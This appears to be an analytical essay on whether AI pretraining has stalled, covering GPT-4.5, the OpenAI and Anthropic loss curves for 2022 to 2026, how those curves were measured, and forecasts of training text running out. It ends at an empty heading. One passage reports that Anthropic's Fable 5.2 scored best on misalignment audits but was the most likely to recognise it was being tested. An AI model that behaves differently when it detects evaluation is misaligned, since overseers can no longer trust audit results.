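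Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, disputed that GPT-4.5 was a disappointment. In The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"*, he explains that OpenAI uses its earlier models to project the next one's performance, and that GPT-4.5 performed as projected for a model with ten times the compute. He said the gain on standard benchmarks was similar to the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Bloomberg's sources had described Orion as a smaller improvement than that, but they were describing the model before OpenAI had finished several months of post-training, which may account for part of the difference. OpenAI did not publish its projections or a loss figure with the release, so outsiders could not check Chen's claim directly.

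DeepMind's formula predicts a modest gain from a tenfold increase in compute. Starting from GPT-4's estimated compute, with 20 tokens per parameter, the predicted loss falls by 0.04 with the 2022 constants and by 0.03 with the 2024 refit. This is only a rough guide to what OpenAI should have expected, because the formula describes DeepMind's methods and text rather than OpenAI's. The Information's comparison also involved very different increases in compute. GPT-4 used about seventy times as much as GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 operations, while GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much as GPT-4.

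The blogger tmychow tested Chen's claim with Meta's Llama 3 family, eight text-only models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months, so its training methods probably changed little between them. He fitted the relation between compute and benchmark scores across the eight models and extended it to GPT-4.5, which scored on or above the trend. This is the best public evidence for Chen's claim, and it conflicts with the lower figure in Epoch's table. But GPT-4.5 used more than six times as much compute as the largest Llama model, so he had to extrapolate well beyond his data. Benchmark scores also depend on post-training, as a reader objected under the post, and nobody can separate its effect from that of pretraining without access to the base models.

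According to tmychow, most of the disappointment came from comparing GPT-4.5 with newer models than GPT-4. Between the two, OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo, several versions of GPT-4o and the first reasoning models. Mid-2024 models such as GPT-4o were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4 and at least comparable in performance, thanks to better data and post-training. Users who compared GPT-4.5 with the model they already had therefore saw only part of its improvement over GPT-4.

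Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes on AI and compute, would not be surprised if loss had kept following the scaling curve. But he thinks the practical value of each tenfold increase has declined, possibly because developers had already trained on all the books and had mostly lower-quality text, such as Reddit comments, left to add. In that case, Chen's claim about the curve could be true even though users had good reason to be unimpressed.

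xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, provides a second example. According to Transformer, it pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any other model up to that time, and assessors did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University suspects that xAI tried to make up for weaker algorithms with money. A second large run that gained little does count somewhat in Ord's favour, though a developer with weaker methods is a poor test of what size can do.

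### Chips and the cost of serving

A shortage of chips certainly affected the release. Quartz reported that Altman called GPT-4.5 "giant" and "expensive", and said OpenAI could not offer it to all paying users at once because it was "out of GPUs". A larger model needs more arithmetic for every token and fills the memory of more chips. The chips that serve it are also unavailable for training its successor, and OpenAI said this trade-off was why it doubted it would keep selling the model.

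On this view, OpenAI had built a good model before it had the hardware to run it cheaply, and better chips would solve the problem, so pretraining had not failed. Ord accepts the facts but argues that if companies cannot afford to serve a heavily pretrained model, that helps explain why pretraining stalled and is not evidence against the stall. He considers the stall at least a temporary slump and possibly a permanent one.

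The two sides differ mainly over what "stalled" means. Ord asks whether adding pretraining compute gives a developer a better product, and in 2025 the cost of serving GPT-4.5 was a good reason to answer no. That cost is little evidence about whether the next tenfold increase in compute will make a model more capable, because a model's price doesn't affect its benchmark scores.

Epoch doubts that serving costs explain much of the decision on GPT-5. OpenAI could have benefited from a larger model without selling it, by training a small model to imitate it (distillation) and selling that instead. Large models may also eventually become cheaper to serve than small ones. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and tmychow expects that one with a bigger base model will need fewer. But at GPT-4.5's prices, it would have had to use about a fifteenth of GPT-4o's output tokens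 to cost the same, so prices had to fall a long way first.

### Whether the data were stale

The Decoder offers a different reason why Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, beat GPT-4.5 in many areas. GPT-4.5's knowledge cut-off was October 2023, and developers had since become much better at generating synthetic data, which is text written by models to train other models. Old data may well explain some of the gap with Claude, but it cannot explain why GPT-4.5 was only narrowly better than GPT-4o, because, as Willison noted, both OpenAI models had the same cut-off.

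A shortage of particular kinds of text fits the evidence better. Two of Bloomberg's sources blamed Orion's weak coding partly on a lack of code to train on. OpenAI had also trained Orion partly on text generated by GPT-4 and o1, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, and one employee feared Orion would resemble those older models in some ways.

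### Larger runs in 2026

In 2025 Epoch forecast that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5, arguing that developers could not keep multiplying post-training compute as quickly as they had been. By one estimate, post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would soon cost about as much as pretraining. You's forecast was that no pretraining run would reach 10^27 operations, five times GPT-4.5's estimated compute, before 2027.

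Outside analysts think it plausible that two models of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and an OpenAI model code-named Spud, were the first big enough to make full use of a training run of 10^27 operations. They assume that the best ratio for a model of this kind is about 120 training tokens per parameter. The usual formula, 6 × N × 120N = 10^27, then gives N of about 1.2 trillion parameters. That counts only the parameters used for any one token. Many large models now use a small share of their parameters for each token, so the whole model might have 5 to 10 trillion. Neither company has confirmed a figure, and even a model big enough to make full use of 10^27 operations may have been trained with fewer.

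The Chinese outlet IT之家 reported that most of the Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, which would be less than half of GPT-4.5's estimated compute. Mythos could be a much larger exception. The steep fall in OpenAI's reported loss in 2026 suggests that GPT-4.5 had not marked the limit of pretraining, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall came from model size.

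## Loss figures published by OpenAI and Anthropic, 2022 to 2026

For years, developers kept the loss of their base models secret, so outsiders judged the state of pretraining from leaks, benchmark scores and satellite images of data centres. OpenAI published its loss figures on 22 November 2026 and Anthropic published its own on 4 December, while the two companies were arguing about how to slow AI development. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and Kaplan replied that loss alone would make a poor limit. The companies' charts are also the most direct public evidence on whether pretraining is still improving. At both companies, loss fell quickly in 2026, after a period in which it barely changed while the models became much more capable.

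### OpenAI's curve

OpenAI measured the average loss per token on internal code that it had held out of training. The test set is a fixed snapshot, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, so OpenAI tested every model from GPT-3.5 onwards on the same code. Pachocki chose this test because OpenAI relies on it most to judge its pretraining. The series starts with GPT-3.5 because OpenAI trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 on data that would make their loss on code a poor guide to their general ability.

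Pachocki's text gives rounded losses for a few models. Kaplan's charts include more exact losses for others, which are listed in a Chinese press report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column below converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens, assuming the losses use natural logarithms.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's internal code | Mean probability of the right token |
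|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40.5% |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 44.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 46.7% |
| Unreleased OpenAI model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48.1% |

The loss of OpenAI's models fell by less than 0.01 from GPT-4 to o3. thezvi notes that it had still changed little by GPT-5.2 and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The exception was GPT-4.5, whose loss was clearly lower than that of the models released around it. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 when it had the lowest loss of the company's released models. Later models did not catch up until 2026, with GPT-5.5, which thezvi puts at about the same level.

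The flat stretch fits the claim by the analysts Kourabi and Patel that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all shared GPT-4o as their base model. Models with the same base model should have nearly the same loss, as GPT-4o, o1 and o3 do.

The loss then dropped from about 0.90 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for the unreleased model. The gap between those two, 0.029, is about as big as GPT-4.5's whole advantage over GPT-4o. Pachocki credits the drop mostly to long-term research and compute, and a smaller part to automation. He says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models, and he thinks it could produce a rush of pretraining advances as soon as 2027.

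He also expects further "transformative capabilities" once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know what they will be. A loss of 0.693 corresponds to a mean probability of one half. If OpenAI's next model improves on the unreleased one by as much as that model improved on GPT-6.2 Astra, its loss will be 0.703, just above this range.

Microsoft provided the only direct comparison between companies. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its AI work, reported that MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, which Microsoft used with OpenAI's permission. He said this was in the same range as the loss of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft splits text into tokens exactly as OpenAI does, so the numbers are comparable. A second developer has therefore reached a loss well below 0.9.

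### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan's chart starts with Claude 1. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan warns readers to compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves, because each company uses its own text and units. So Claude 1's loss of 0.313 does not mean that it predicted text three times as well as GPT-3.5. The dates below come from Anthropic's chart, and the ability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which combines results on many benchmarks into a single number.

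| Model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's test | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | late 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
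| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Claude's loss fell by 11% between March 2023 and June 2024, or about 0.7% a month, and then stayed the same for three successive Sonnet models. Between April and November 2026 it fell by 10%, or about 1.4% a month. It fell by 19% from the Sonnet models to the newest internal model, and the loss of OpenAI's models fell by the same proportion from GPT-4o to the unreleased one. The match is probably a coincidence, since the companies measure loss on different texts with different minimum possible losses, but both curves have a flat stretch followed by a fall.

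When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it attributed the model's jump in ability to human research and kept the details secret. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes this explanation and a guess by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that Anthropic had scaled up pretraining or improved it. The drop in loss from 0.279 to 0.250 supports Greenblatt's guess but doesn't show whether Anthropic used more scale or better methods.

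Anthropic's statements about compute suggest that much of the progress came from better methods. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on the day Kaplan's article came out that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Claude. Most Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations, and many took far fewer. Kaplan explains that better algorithms have contributed so much to recent progress that a model's loss is a much better guide to its ability than its training compute. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 operations, though it would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

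In March 2025, Willison quoted a note by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. Anthropic had told Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger. Most of the 2026 models may well be bigger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and still fall below 10^26. Anthropic has a stake in how people interpret these figures because California and New York use 10^26 operations as a threshold in their AI laws, and it has been asking lawmakers to lower that threshold to 10^25.

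### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan's best evidence that loss misses much of a model's ability is a comparison of four OpenAI models.

| Model | Loss | AECI | Gain over GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 15.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 22 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 10 |

OpenAI used RL to train o1 and o3 as reasoning models, and this raised o1's score 15.5 points above GPT-4o's with no change in loss. GPT-4.5 gained 10 points from pretraining alone, with a loss 0.028 lower. On Epoch AI's own index, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. At the faster rate, 22 points is about 19 months of progress.

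Claude models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have the same loss, but Claude 3.6 scored 2.9 points more than Claude 3.5, and Claude 3.7 scored 7.6 points more than Claude 3.6. Claude 3.7 was the first of them to offer long reasoning before an answer. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper bound.

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of RL, for several reasons:

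- The 15.5 points that separate o1 from GPT-4o come from RL together with the extra inference compute that o1 uses.
- OpenAI did not give GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o the same post-training. Some of the 10-point gain could come from better post-training, or GPT-4.5 could have gained more with the post-training that GPT-4o received.
- The gains may not simply add up. A base model with a lower loss might gain more from the same RL, and OpenAI never released a reasoning model built on GPT-4.5 that would let outsiders check.

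To separate the two effects, a researcher would put several base models with different losses through the same training, then test each with the same inference compute. Anthropic came closest with Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, which went through post-training in the same batch. Fable 5.2's loss was 0.006 lower, and it scored 2 points higher. That 2-point gap could be noise, since the 90% intervals Epoch AI gives for o1 and o3 on its public index are about 3 points wide.

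The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a candidate's ability from which questions they get right and how hard those questions are. Anthropic adapted the index for internal use. It corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview the day after publication to make clear that its version differed from the public one. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes on the index, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Few results link those benchmarks to the public ones, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Epoch's public scores are 142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3, a gap of about 4 points, while Anthropic found a gap of 6.5. Anthropic also tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configurations, so its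 scores may favour Claude, though this does not affect comparisons among OpenAI's own models.

The comparison also doesn't resolve the disagreement between Pachocki and Kaplan about RL. The scores in the table would be the same whether GPT-4o's base model already had the abilities behind the extra 22 points or o1 and o3 learned them after pretraining. No developer has published an experiment that trains one base model with RL until more RL adds nothing.

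### Two speed-ups at different times

Improvements in ability and loss sped up at different times. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was flat, and links it to reasoning models and the growing use of RL. According to 机器之心, METR found on 24 November that OpenAI's loss had been falling about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, without a similar acceleration in the index. METR concluded that a given drop in loss does not correspond to a consistent gain in ability.

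OpenAI's figures show roughly how much the rate varies. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, each 0.01 reduction in loss accompanied a gain of 3.6 AECI points. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 176.4, the gain was only 1.9 points per 0.01, even though some of it must have come from additional RL. This fits poorly with Pachocki's expectation that small improvements in loss will bring larger leaps as the loss nears its floor. It doesn't refute that expectation, because nobody knows how close the floor is. Also, the index's statistical model determines the spacing of its points, so a point may not represent the same amount of ability at 130 as at 170.

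Two explanations could reconcile the steady index with the falling loss. RL may have been adding less each year by 2026, with better pretraining making up the difference. Or the benchmarks may have become too easy to measure the full gain, though Epoch adds harder ones to its index over time. Results from Anthropic's internal models suggest that ability can improve faster when loss falls faster. The models gained 10.5 points on the company's private index between August and November 2026, while their loss fell from 0.238 to 0.225. This evidence is inconclusive because it consists of three data points from one company.

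### Whether the shape of the curve is real

Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but thinks it is possible. Several features of the test could distort different parts of the curve.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer one has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens instead of about 100,000, so it tends to split text into fewer, longer tokens. Each of these is harder to predict because it contains more text. Suppose a model's total loss on a file is 900. If the file has 1,000 tokens, the average loss per token is 0.90. If the new tokenizer splits the same file into 950 tokens and the model predicts the text equally well, the average rises to 0.947. A rise of this size would have hidden an improvement larger than the one from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5.

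Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its chart corrects for the change of tokenizer. If it does not, GPT-4o may have been a real improvement on GPT-4, in which case the flat stretch began a year later than it seems to. Loss would still be flat from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

Suleyman suggests that companies report bits per byte in future, so that the tokenizer no longer matters:

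bits per byte = total loss ÷ (ln 2 × number of bytes)

If the file above has 4,000 bytes, the result is 900 ÷ (0.693 × 4,000), or about 0.32, regardless of how many tokens the program splits it into. The companies would also have to use the same text for their figures to be comparable, and Suleyman acknowledges that Microsoft's access to OpenAI's test set is a special case.

OpenAI admits that the test set is small, which makes tiny differences unreliable, such as the 0.002 between o1 and o3. The small sample is unlikely to explain the fall of 0.17 from o3 to the unreleased model, because OpenAI tested both on the same code, and an unusually easy or hard sample would have affected both.

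Measuring loss only on code could be a bigger problem. Training a model on more code lowers its loss on code, whether or not the model improves at anything else. OpenAI had reason to do this after 2024, when people familiar with the model that became GPT-4.5 blamed its weak programming partly on a shortage of code to train on. Newer models may also know more recent programming libraries that OpenAI's engineers use, which would lower their loss without making them better at reasoning. If either effect is large, the steep fall in 2026 overstates the general improvement.

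GPT-4.5's results show that predicting code is different from writing it. The model had a lower loss on OpenAI's code than o3, but fixed far fewer bugs on SWE-bench Verified than o3-mini.

The choice of dates can also make the end of a curve look steeper. Both companies seem to plot released models by release date and internal models by when they were available internally. Anthropic's August internal model already had a loss of 0.238, but customers got a comparable model only with Fable 5.2, which had a loss of 0.237. Switching from release dates to internal dates removes the delay before release, which accounts for part of the apparent acceleration at the end of the curve.

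Anthropic's curve is the best evidence against Ord's worry. Its test uses different text and units and was not affected by OpenAI's change of tokenizer, yet its loss also stayed flat and then fell faster in 2026. An error specific to OpenAI's test probably would not produce the same shape at Anthropic, though both tests could still share an error. No independent organisation has reported checking either company's numbers, and each company chose its own test text. Microsoft's result shows that another company can run OpenAI's test, but it confirms only Microsoft's own score.

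Loss figures would become less trustworthy if developers had a reason to inflate them, such as staying within a limit. Kaplan lists several ways to do so without weakening the finished product. A developer could change how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, add other training goals, or test the model on text formatted differently from its training data. It could also use text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once instead of predicting it token by token, or move some next-token training into the RL stage. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a higher one would do the developer almost no harm. Developers could also make some of these changes for legitimate reasons, so loss figures may become harder to compare over time even if nobody cheats.

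### Whether lower loss brought the new abilities

Pachocki links the latest fall in loss to new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity, but he concedes that OpenAI could not predict which abilities would appear at which loss. If nobody can predict which abilities will appear at a loss of 0.70, finding new ones there would be weak evidence for the theory, because most new models have some new abilities.

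The model that produced the mathematical results differed from its predecessors in more than its loss. Some of the improvement probably came from RL on problems with checkable answers, which are plentiful in mathematics. OpenAI could test this by applying the same RL to an older base model with a loss near 0.90 and trying it on the same open problems. If that model also solved them, the lower loss would not have been necessary.

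Two other findings support a causal link between lower loss and capability. GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o across the board without being trained as a reasoning model, as we would expect if lower loss helps by itself. 机器之心 also reports that OpenAI found models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning as their loss falls. Kaplan accepts this result, though it is inconvenient for him. It cannot come just from longer chains of reasoning, and it suggests that better pretraining lets a model work out more of a problem internally.

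Kaplan adds some preliminary evidence that larger base models behave better after training. Anthropic ran automated audits for misaligned behaviour on four models from the same batch of post-training. Lower scores are better, and from the smallest base model to the largest they were 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan thinks more capable base models generalise better from alignment training. But Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may partly explain its low score.

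Together, the figures make it likely that lower loss contributes to ability. They don't give a reliable estimate of how much, because every large improvement in loss since 2025 has coincided with more and better RL.

It is also unknown how much further the loss can fall, because the published figures are compatible with a floor of either 0.50 or 0.70 on OpenAI's code. If the floor is 0.50, OpenAI removed 43% of the avoidable loss between GPT-4o and its unreleased model. If it is 0.70, OpenAI removed 84%, and pretraining can lower the loss only a little further.

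### Why nobody can fit a scaling law to these figures

Fitting a scaling law takes figures for parameters, data or compute, and the companies published only losses and dates. Even a simplified law that depends on compute alone has three unknown constants:

L = E + K/C^c

L is the loss, E the floor and C the compute, while K and c determine how fast the loss approaches the floor. OpenAI's chart gives L for each model but not C, so each model adds one equation and one unknown. The eight OpenAI models in the table above give eight equations with eleven unknowns, and adding more models would not help.

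Outside estimates of compute can fill some of the gaps, but combined with DeepMind's 2022 constants, they imply a floor higher than losses OpenAI has already reached. GPT-4.5 used roughly ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and its loss was about 0.034 lower. By DeepMind's constants, a tenfold increase removes about 30% of the loss above the floor. If 0.034 was 30% of that loss, GPT-4 was about 0.11 above the floor, which puts the floor at about 0.80. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is already 0.761. Epoch's estimates of GPT-4.5's compute range from 5 to 21 times GPT-4's, which put the floor between about 0.76 and 0.82. The loss of OpenAI's unreleased model, 0.732, is below that whole range.

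At least one of the assumptions must be wrong. DeepMind estimated its constants on web text, and code may follow a different curve. The change of tokenizer may have hidden part of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which would make the floor seem too high. OpenAI also changed its training methods between the models, and a better method can change all three constants. Even the fitted floor can change, because it includes both the randomness in the text and any loss that a particular method can't remove at any size.

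Even with perfect compute figures, outsiders would therefore still need the loss and compute of several models of different sizes, all trained with the same method and data. OpenAI probably has such results, since it uses earlier models to project the performance of the next. Kaplan says that developers use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

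## The forecast that training text would run out

At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a hundred times the compute requires ten times the text, and the supply of human writing grows much more slowly than that. The best-known forecast of when it will run out is *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), an Epoch AI paper revised in 2024. In the first version, developers would exhaust high-quality English text by 2024, according to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023). The revision covers all public human text and gives a median year of 2028, with a likely range of 2026 to 2032.

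### How much text there is

Villalobos and colleagues used Google's index as a proxy for the web that search engines can reach. They estimated that it holds 250 billion pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text on each and 4 bytes to a token:

250 × 10^9 × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they arrived at a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. As a check, they estimated how much text internet users upload each year and added up the yearly totals. This gave 3,100 trillion tokens, which is an upper bound because it includes pages that search engines cannot index.

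The team judged from experiments on filtering web pages that developers can train on 10% to 40% of this text without hurting performance, or about 50 to 200 trillion tokens. They then multiplied by three to five, because a model can train on the same text more than once. Epoch AI summarises the result as an "effective" stock of 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The forecast therefore already includes repeated training, so it would be a mistake to count it again as a way round the limit.

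On the demand side, the largest training sets had grown about 2.4 times a year and stood at around 10 trillion tokens in 2024. That trend gives 24 trillion tokens in 2025, 58 trillion in 2026 and about 330 trillion in 2028. The team averaged it with a second projection based on compute, which assumes 20 tokens per parameter:

D = √(20 × C ÷ 6)

Demand meets supply when D, the number of tokens, is about 400 trillion and C, the compute, is about 5 × 10^28 operations. If developers train on five times as many tokens per parameter to make their models cheaper to run, the date comes a year earlier and the compute falls to about 6 × 10^27 operations.

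The year in which text is forecast to run out depends less on the size of the stock than the wide intervals suggest, because demand grows fast. The team assumed that the stock grows by 0% to 10% a year. Raising the rate from 10% to 20% for a decade would make the stock about 2.5 times as large, but demand grows by roughly that factor every year.

### Training sets in 2025 and 2026

Meta said it trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, but the companies with the largest models rarely disclose such figures. The same formula gives a rough estimate of token counts from compute. The table uses the standard ratio of 20 tokens per parameter and the ratio of 120 that some analysts assume for very large 2026 models. It treats all the compute as pretraining, so the real token counts are probably lower.

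| Run | Compute (operations) | Tokens at 20 per parameter | Tokens at 120 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling for most Claude models of 2026 | 10^26 | 18 trillion | 45 trillion |
| GPT-4.5 (outside estimate) | 2 × 10^26 | 26 trillion | 63 trillion |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 41 trillion | 100 trillion |
| A run of 10^27 | 10^27 | 58 trillion | 141 trillion |

xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, is the largest known training run on Epoch AI's list. It was ahead of the forecast's trend for 2025, while most 2026 Claude models were behind the trend for 2026. None of the named runs comes near the central estimate of 300 trillion tokens, though the highest figure for Grok 4 equals the bottom of the estimate's interval.

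### Training on the same text again

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on different amounts of repeated text. They fitted a formula for how much fresh text a repeated text is worth:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the amount of unique text, and R is the number of times it is repeated after the first pass, so four passes give R = 3. R* is a constant that controls how quickly repeated text loses value, and it was about 15 in the experiments. D′ replaces the number of training tokens in DeepMind's scaling law.

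Take 10 trillion unique tokens and four passes. The model processes 40 trillion tokens, and the formula gives

D′ = 10 + 10 × 15 × (1 − e^(−3/15)) ≈ 10 + 27.2 = 37.2 trillion

The 30 trillion repeated tokens are worth 27.2 trillion fresh ones, or 91% each on average.

| Passes over 10 trillion tokens | Tokens processed | Worth in fresh tokens | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
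| 2 | 20 trillion | 19.7 trillion | 97% |
| 4 | 40 trillion | 37.2 trillion | 91% |
| 8 | 80 trillion | 65.9 trillion | 80% |
| 16 | 160 trillion | 104.8 trillion | 63% |

The total can never exceed 160 trillion, however many passes follow. The team's most direct test compared two models with 8.7 billion parameters. One was trained on four passes over 44 billion tokens, and the other on a single pass over 178 billion. The first model's loss was only 0.5% higher.

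Newer measurements are less favourable to repeating text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared each repeated run with measured runs on fresh text instead of inferring the value from a fitted law. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% of fresh text, close to the older result. But with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, the average value of a repeated token fell to half that of a fresh one after four or five passes. With 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes. At eight passes, the value was about 65% with 300 tokens per parameter and zero or below with 5.

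The older formula assumes that repetition never does harm, so it cannot produce a value below zero. But of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter did worse. They also predict that, for a fixed body of text, more compute eventually raises the loss, whether it goes to a bigger model or to more passes. Repeating one block of text several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with spreading the repeats out. Their main experiments used models of at most 361 million parameters, so the exact numbers can't be assumed to hold for models thousands of times larger.

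The disagreement affects loss less than it affects token counts. If DeepMind had had only a quarter of Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, a single pass over them would have raised the loss by 0.077, by the 2022 constants. Four passes would have raised it by 0.003 if Muennighoff and colleagues are right about the value of repeated tokens. If each repeated token is worth half a fresh one, four passes would have raised it by 0.023, which still avoids 70% of the increase from a single pass.

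### Text written by models

Models can also write their own training text. OpenAI's models reportedly produced about 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues note that this is not far from their estimate of the number of high-quality words in Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages behind most open training sets.

Training on model-generated text can cause model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues found in 2023 that when each model trains on the output of the one before, the outputs become more uniform and less realistic, because information about the original human text is lost. As a simplified example, suppose a fact appears in 1 of every 1,000 human documents, and each new model trains on 100,000 documents. The first sample contains the fact about 100 times, give or take 10, so the first model's estimate of how common it is will typically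 be off by about 10%. The second model trains only on the first one's output, so it inherits this error and adds its own. The combined size of independent errors grows with the square root of their number, so by the 25th model the typical error is about 50%. A fact that began in 1 of every 10,000 documents has nearly an even chance of having vanished by then, and no later model can recover it.

Now suppose developers keep the human documents and add each model's output to the pile. The 25th batch is one twenty-fifth of the pile, so its error counts for one twenty-fifth as much. The typical error then never exceeds 13%, however many models follow. Real models also have systematic biases, which this example ignores.

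Experiments with mixtures of human and generated text point the same way. Villalobos and colleagues cite several in which mixing limited the damage, including work by Shumailov and colleagues. They also cite studies in which synthetic text brought diminishing or negative returns, and they call the evidence mixed. No developer has a reason to throw away its human text, so the collapse experiments are a poor guide to what developers do on purpose. They are more useful for understanding what happens by accident as generated pages spread across the web and into later crawls. Filtering out generated pages is hard. OpenAI instructs its contractors not to use AI detectors because "they are not reliable", according to *Des prestataires chargés de former l'IA d'OpenAI ont été licenciés*, a French account of reporting by 404 Media. According to the same account, contractors lost their jobs for using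 AI to do work that OpenAI wanted from people.

Synthetic data has worked best where a program can check it. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems entirely from generated examples. Developers now generate practice tasks in bulk for reinforcement learning, mostly in mathematics and programming. Programs cannot check ordinary prose in the same way, and it is unclear how well synthetic data works there.

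### Images, licences and private messages

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the world's images are equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion. Together with the indexed web, that is about 4.2 times as much material as the web alone. If demand grew 2.4 times a year, it would use up the extra material in about 20 months, even if a language model learned as much from a token of video as from a token of text, which nobody has shown. Combining different kinds of data can improve training, though. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code to English text helped as much as doubling the text, even on tests of ordinary language.

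Private text is a larger reserve in principle. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold something like a quadrillion tokens, and using all of it would delay the bottleneck by about a year and a half. Villalobos and colleagues doubt that anyone could use it all, because training on private messages would gravely violate people's privacy, the writing is probably worse than web text, and rival companies own different parts of it. Companies do use some of it, though. LinkedIn trains its AI on members' posts and group messages, according to Heffernan's *A KXCO warning*, a piece by a vendor of private AI systems. OpenAI has also hired contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, according to the French account.

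Licensing improves the quality of training text more than it adds volume. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI and Google were racing to secure good sources and sometimes paying for them. Heffernan reports that a US court found Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites. At 100,000 words each, these would come to about 0.9 trillion tokens, or less than 2% of even the low estimate of usable web text. Paying people to write more doesn't help much either, because ten million people typing for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year but cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. A developer could lose every book and still have most of its tokens, so copyright matters mainly for access to the best text.

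### Whether text limits progress

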